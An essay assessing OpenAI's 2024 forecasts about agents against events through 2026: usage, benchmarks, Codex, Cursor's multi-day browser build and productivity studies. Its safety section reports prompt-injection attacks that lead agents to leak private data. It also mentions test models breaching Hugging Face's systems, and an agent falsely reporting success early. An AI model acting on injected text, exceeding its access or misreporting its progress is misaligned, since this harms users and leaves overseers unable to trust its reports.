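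One agent could match professionals half the time in OpenAI's test and 1.3% of the time in the Remote Labor Index because the tasks were different. OpenAI's tasks mostly produced documents and spreadsheets, which suit a language model. Many freelance projects in the Index require drawings, sound or three-dimensional models, and a client will reject a project that is only mostly right. The Index is therefore a harsh test of office work, but it fairly tests the broader idea that agents were ready to "join the workforce". Neither test's 2025 results should be applied to the much stronger models of 2026.

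### How many people used ChatGPT agent

Altman had written in "Reflections" that agents might materially change what companies produce in 2025. A year later, The Information called that forecast "overly optimistic" and reported that few people were using ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's main general-purpose agent. It peaked at about four million weekly users around its launch, which was 11% of paying users, the only ones who had access, but under 1% of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A few months later, it had fewer than one million. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent. The company halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

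The Information's source said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites problems with speed, reliability and security. These explanations are compatible, since someone who can order groceries in five minutes has little reason to supervise an agent that takes fifteen, and the agent often failed at the harder jobs that would justify the wait.

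OpenAI moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and later shut down the Operator website. It has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work.

### A year of agents or a decade of them

On the day Operator came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "2025 is the year of agents", according to Kowatek's *Meet OpenAI’s Operator, an AI agent that navigates the web for you*. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, objected to such slogans on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, saying he thought it would be the decade of agents. He compared agents to an employee or intern who could be given real work, and he thought they fell short because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, were poor at using computers, and didn't remember what they were taught. Based on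 his experience of earlier AI forecasts, he expected these problems to take about ten years to solve.

At the start of 2025, Willison predicted that agents would not happen. In his review of the year, he still saw no assistant that could do anything a user asked. But he had come to define an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and he wrote that agents in this sense had arrived and were extremely useful, especially for programming and search.

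Karpathy and Willison disagreed less than the slogans suggest. Karpathy said in the same interview that he used coding agents every day, and Willison agreed that nobody had built a general digital employee. The evidence from 2025 supports Karpathy's view of general office work and Willison's view of search, where deep research was already useful to people who checked its reports. Karpathy's ten-year estimate now looks too long for at least one item on his list, computer use, which improved very quickly over the following year.

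### Whether OpenAI declared level three

OpenAI does not appear to have announced reaching level three, although Altman had announced reaching level two. At Operator's launch, Altman called it "the beginning of our step into agents" and defined agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently". This definition is close to the slide's wording and doesn't mention days. He came closest to declaring level three in June 2025, when he wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the year had seen the arrival of agents able to do real cognitive work, but he did not mention the scale.

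By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were talking about AGI again. Axios reported that Brockman said he believed the company had reached it with GPT-6 Astra, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Altman had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. At DevDay he had offered the five levels as a replacement for the term, but they are of little use for that purpose if the company doesn't announce when it reaches the next one.

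### Safety and trust as the "long haul"

Altman had told developers that OpenAI was "pretty close" to making computer-use agents capable enough, and that safety would take longer. He was too optimistic about capability. Almost four months later, Operator succeeded on OSWorld tasks only about half as often as people did.

Altman was right that safety would be hard. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The agent made 13 harmful mistakes, five of which were severe or hard to undo, such as e-mailing the wrong person and setting a medicine reminder for the wrong date. At that rate, an agent doing 20 such tasks a day would make about one serious mistake daily.

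OpenAI's main remedy was to have the agent ask the user for confirmation before acting. Operator did so in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimated that this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On sensitive websites such as e-mail services, OpenAI added a "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This ruled out level three as Bloomberg described it on those sites, because a user would have had to watch the agent for several days.

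Hidden instructions (prompt injection) were harder to deal with. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The attacks worked 62% of the time without safeguards and 23% of the time after OpenAI's work on the model. OpenAI considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning. A second model, which monitored the screen for suspicious text, caught 76 of 77 attacks in a separate test.

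ChatGPT agent had access to more private data, and its results were mixed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with the o3 version of Operator on attacks that security testers had devised:

| Type of attack through the visual browser | Operator with o3 resisted | ChatGPT agent resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 89% | 95% |
| Leaking private data already in the conversation | 80% | 78% |
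| Fetching private data and then leaking it | 75% | 67% |

These figures are for the model alone, without the monitors and confirmations that would stop some attacks, but the newer and more capable agent was still worse at resisting the most damaging kind of attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the product's overall risk was higher than Operator's. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers could not steal its contents, and restricted the command line's internet access.

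On launch day, Altman called the agent experimental in a post on X and advised against using it for high-stakes tasks or giving it much personal information. This advice rules out much of what people would want from an assistant with access to their email.

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models under test had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This failure was different from a shopping agent following a hidden instruction, and more serious, because the danger came from the models' own actions.

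### Computer-use agents in late 2026

The best agents now do better than the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test on which Operator scored 38.1%. The aggregator gentic.news lists a mid-priced Anthropic model at 72.1% in February 2026, about level with people, and several stronger models from that spring at 79% to 83%. The corrections make the old and new scores only roughly comparable. The highest score also depended partly on the test setup, since an Anthropic model reached 82.8% only after its zoom tool was fixed and it was allowed to write more per turn. Still, agents went from about half the human success rate to above it in little more than a year, and they reached that level about a year and a half after Altman called the capability "pretty close".

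OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026, as an agent for "longer, more involved tasks". It works across a user's apps and files, produces finished documents and spreadsheets, and asks the user to approve important actions. On a desktop computer, it can also use local files and programs with the user's permission.

On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. A user gives a dot a goal, connects it to the apps it needs and sets what it may do without asking. The dot has its own computer in the cloud, keeps working between conversations and returns results for review. Of OpenAI's general-purpose agents, dots come closest to the Bloomberg wording of level three, and they arrived almost exactly two years after DevDay. OpenAI has not said in its release notes how long a dot can usefully work on one job or how often it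 succeeds. Access is limited mainly to subscribers on the more expensive plans, and individual subscribers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area could not use dots at launch.

More people use OpenAI's agents now than in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported a company estimate that ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex together had about 10 million weekly users in July. Codex alone had roughly 8 million by mid-July, more than a million of whom used it for work other than software development.

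## Coding agents and work that lasts for days

The Bloomberg wording of level three is about running time, while Altman talked at DevDay about human task time. The agent's speed connects the two:

human task time = running time × the agent's speed relative to a person

The time agents spend on a task and the time people would need for it can differ enormously. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, published a web browser called FastRender that its agents had written in about a week. According to Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), average programmers would need about 110 person-years to write that much code. Most of the difference came from the number of agents, which peaked at about 2,000.

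A single agent gains much less, since METR usually finds agents only several times faster than people. An agent five times as fast as a person, running for three days without a break, would do 72 × 5 = 360 hours of human work, or nine working weeks. The Bloomberg wording becomes harder to meet as agents get faster, because a fast agent needs a very long job to run for several days.

### Codex

OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, on 16 May 2025. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and Codex starts an isolated computer in the cloud with a copy of the project's code. The model reads and edits files, runs the project's tests and revises its work until the tests pass. It then presents the changes with logs of its commands and test results. The developer can ask for revisions or open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the shared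 code.

Codex avoided several problems that held Operator back. It worked in text, so it did not have to read a screen. Its mistakes stayed in its copy of the code until a person accepted them, and running the tests let it find many of them first. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the first version ran on codex-1, a version of o3 trained further with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. It had no internet access at launch, and a developer could not correct it while it worked. OpenAI's engineers mostly gave it repetitive jobs, such as renaming things and writing tests.

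At launch, Codex typically took between 1 and 30 minutes per task. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that by September, a new model, GPT-5-Codex, had worked alone for more than seven hours on large tasks. The model also varied its effort more than GPT-5 did. It wrote 94% less than GPT-5 on the 10% of OpenAI staff requests that needed the least text, and spent about twice as long on the 10% that needed the most.

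In November, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported a new longest run of more than 24 hours. The obstacle had been the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, which fills with old commands and error messages during a long session. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to shorten its history when the window was nearly full, keeping what mattered and continuing in a fresh window, as many times as the task required. OpenAI calls this compaction.

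These are the longest runs OpenAI chose to mention. It did not publish how often such runs succeeded, and The Decoder noted that the company gave no details of the 24-hour workloads. Run lengths are also weak evidence of how hard the tasks were. GPT-5, the model behind GPT-5-Codex, had a time horizon of a little over two hours, so a seven-hour run was either an unusually successful attempt at a hard task or a slow attempt at an easier one. Still, OpenAI's longest reported run grew from half an hour to a full day in six months, which put it within a factor of two or three of "several days".

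Anthropic's rival product, Claude Code, came out as a research preview in February 2025. It first ran in the developer's terminal, where it edited their files directly and asked permission before risky steps. Anthropic also reported long runs earlier than OpenAI. In May 2025 it said a customer had run Claude Opus 4 on a programming job for seven hours, and in September it said Claude Sonnet 4.5 could stay on task for more than 30 hours. By February 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, according to METR (2026).

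### The first run of several days

The first well-documented run of several days is Cursor's browser project, which the company made public on 14 January 2026. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) described it as one of the first times an AI system had worked on a complex, open-ended software project for a week without human guidance. The agents ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

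Several earlier designs failed. Cursor's engineer Wilson Lin began with one agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and kept telling it to continue. It lost track of the plan and reported success long before it had finished. Lin then had many equal agents coordinate through a shared file, which they had to lock before editing. Agents failed to release the lock, so 20 of them did about as much work as one to three. They also avoided the difficult parts, since no agent was responsible for the whole project.

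The design that worked was a hierarchy of agents, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A planning agent was responsible for the whole goal and wrote no code. It divided the project among other planners, which gave small tasks to workers. Each worker completed its task in its own copy of the code and sent back a report with any concerns, so no single agent had to remember a week of work. This arrangement seems to fit Bloomberg's wording, which refers to "systems", but it is quite different from a single digital employee working on one job for days.

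In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reported more than a million lines of code from the browser run. Software Improvement Group counted over three million, so its estimate of 110 person-years may cover more than that run produced. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) learned that once the system had started, nobody could steer it and Lin could only stop it. But Lin had spent weeks working out what to ask for before the system ran for a week without human help. He had revised the instructions between earlier runs, after one version of the browser turned out to have an architecture that could not support a full browser.

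The result was poor at first. Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code would not compile, meaning a computer could not turn it into a working program. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. This was partly deliberate. Lin had found that when every commit had to be error-free, hundreds of agents stopped to fix the same typo, so he tolerated a small, steady rate of mistakes. That is a sensible way to run the experiment, but Cursor should have published a version that worked.

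Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser, and Willison (2026) describes following them in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The browser displayed real web pages mostly correctly, though a huge plus sign appeared beside Google's search button. JavaScript, the language that makes most modern websites interactive, did not work because an agent had switched off the unfinished part. The agents had also used an existing library for page layout, although the goal was to build a browser from scratch. Willison was still very surprised, because earlier that month he had predicted a browser of about this quality for 2029.

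Software Improvement Group rated the code 1.3 out of 5 stars for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in well-built code. The firm sells the software that produces these ratings, but its finding agrees with what others saw. The firm also cited an estimate that the project would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

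Cursor's other long run is in some ways more impressive. Over more than three weeks, it converted part of Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's automatic tests but still needed careful human review. In February 2026 Cursor offered long-running agents to customers. Cursor's *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* lists early testers' runs of 25, 30 and 36 hours, the longest of which built a chat platform. Systems that worked for days therefore existed about fifteen months after DevDay, and customers could buy something close to them a month later.

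### Did programmers produce more?

If agents were going to change what companies produced in 2025, as Altman had suggested, the change should have shown first in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier randomized trials had found developers 21–56% faster with AI on isolated tasks. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found a slowdown on real projects. In that trial, run for METR in early 2025, 16 developers did 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

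Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Random assignment makes this good evidence for these people and tools, but the result may not apply to beginners, people on unfamiliar projects, or anyone using the agents released later that year.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

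By then the method was becoming unreliable. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Since AI would likely have helped most with the missing people and tasks, METR thinks the true speedup was larger than it measured. The refusals suggest that developers found AI useful, but developers in the first trial had also been sure that AI was helping them.

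He and colleagues followed a whole company for longer. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, within a year, by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have credited AI with a difference that existed before. He and colleagues compared each developer with the same person's earlier record. In words, their basic model is:

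log(monthly pull requests) = developer's own level + β₁ × (using AI) + β₂ × (after the announcement) + error

β₁ is the change when an individual developer starts using AI, and β₂ is any change after June 2025 that affected everyone. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with practice. The company didn't approach its target until the tenth month. With stricter controls for whatever else changed in each calendar month, the gain was about 1.5-fold.

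Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the pull requests got larger, so the engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, but each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests. Automated review overtook human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The firm gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, which makes it a favourable case, and developers chose when to start. I would treat the doubling as roughly what a keen company could achieve by spring 2026, not as a typical result.

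A pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers and compared adopters with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the versions that users can install. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

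Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists' standard formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that coding (*C*) and the human work around it (*H*) start out equally important and both equal 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

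*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Multiplying *C* by 2.8 (a 180% increase) raises *Y* by only 24%, and even infinitely fast coding would raise it by just 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the 24% result is close to the observed 30%. On this account, agents will change final output much more once they can also review and decide.

AI companies report bigger gains among their own staff. OpenAI said in November 2025 that its engineers had shipped about 70% more pull requests since adopting Codex. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies more than a doubling of researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The long-winded code in Cursor's browser is a reason to doubt that assumption, and others at METR disagree with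 Kwa.

### Scientific discovery

Altman had forecast, less confidently, that faster scientific discovery would follow agents in "not a long time". On 8 September 2026, 23 months after DevDay, OpenAI published a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can do so under a smooth outside force, with speeds becoming infinite. A computer checked the proof. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

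The result bears on both levels three and four, because the agents worked for days and produced something new. Eighty-eight hours is more than three and a half days, which is long enough to meet Bloomberg's wording of level three. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they ran for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. The task can't be measured by how long it takes a person, since no person had finished it. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them side by side. A proof is different because the steps of the final argument depend on each other, even though agents can try many approaches at once.

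Whether the agents reached level four again depends on the wording, and also on the dispute over who thought of the method. OpenAI's slide described level four only as AI that can "aid in invention", and the agents did that whoever is right. The Bloomberg wording requires AI to come up with the innovation. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the idea and the agents carried it through, which would be extraordinary work but weaker evidence for level four. If OpenAI is right, the agents seem to fully meet the Bloomberg definition in mathematics.

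A single famous theorem also falls short of the faster discovery across science that Altman described. Mathematics suits agents unusually well because a computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs years of trials. OpenAI's plans put the wider change later. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in June that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028.

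### AGI in 2026, and a month of work in an hour

In the same June essay, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treated AGI as something still to come. They wanted to give everyone "a personal AGI" and wrote about a transition to a "post-AGI world". By the time GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, Altman was dismissing the term AGI as marketing. But when Brockman was asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported.

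The studies of programmers don't come close to showing that AI meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, though their data end before Astra's release. The Navier–Stokes proof, published five days after the release, shows that agents can outdo people at one very difficult kind of work.

Altman's boldest forecast about agents is that they will do a month of work in an hour by 2030, so it cannot be judged yet. METR (2026) counts a month as 167 working hours, so a single agent would have to be 167 times as fast as a person, far beyond the "several times" that METR usually sees. Large groups of agents can already produce code at that rate. Cursor's browser, at 110 person-years of work in a week, comes to almost eight person-months per hour, or more than two if only a third of the code came from that run. But Cursor's agents still took a week to deliver it, and the browser displayed the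 buttons on Google's home page incorrectly.
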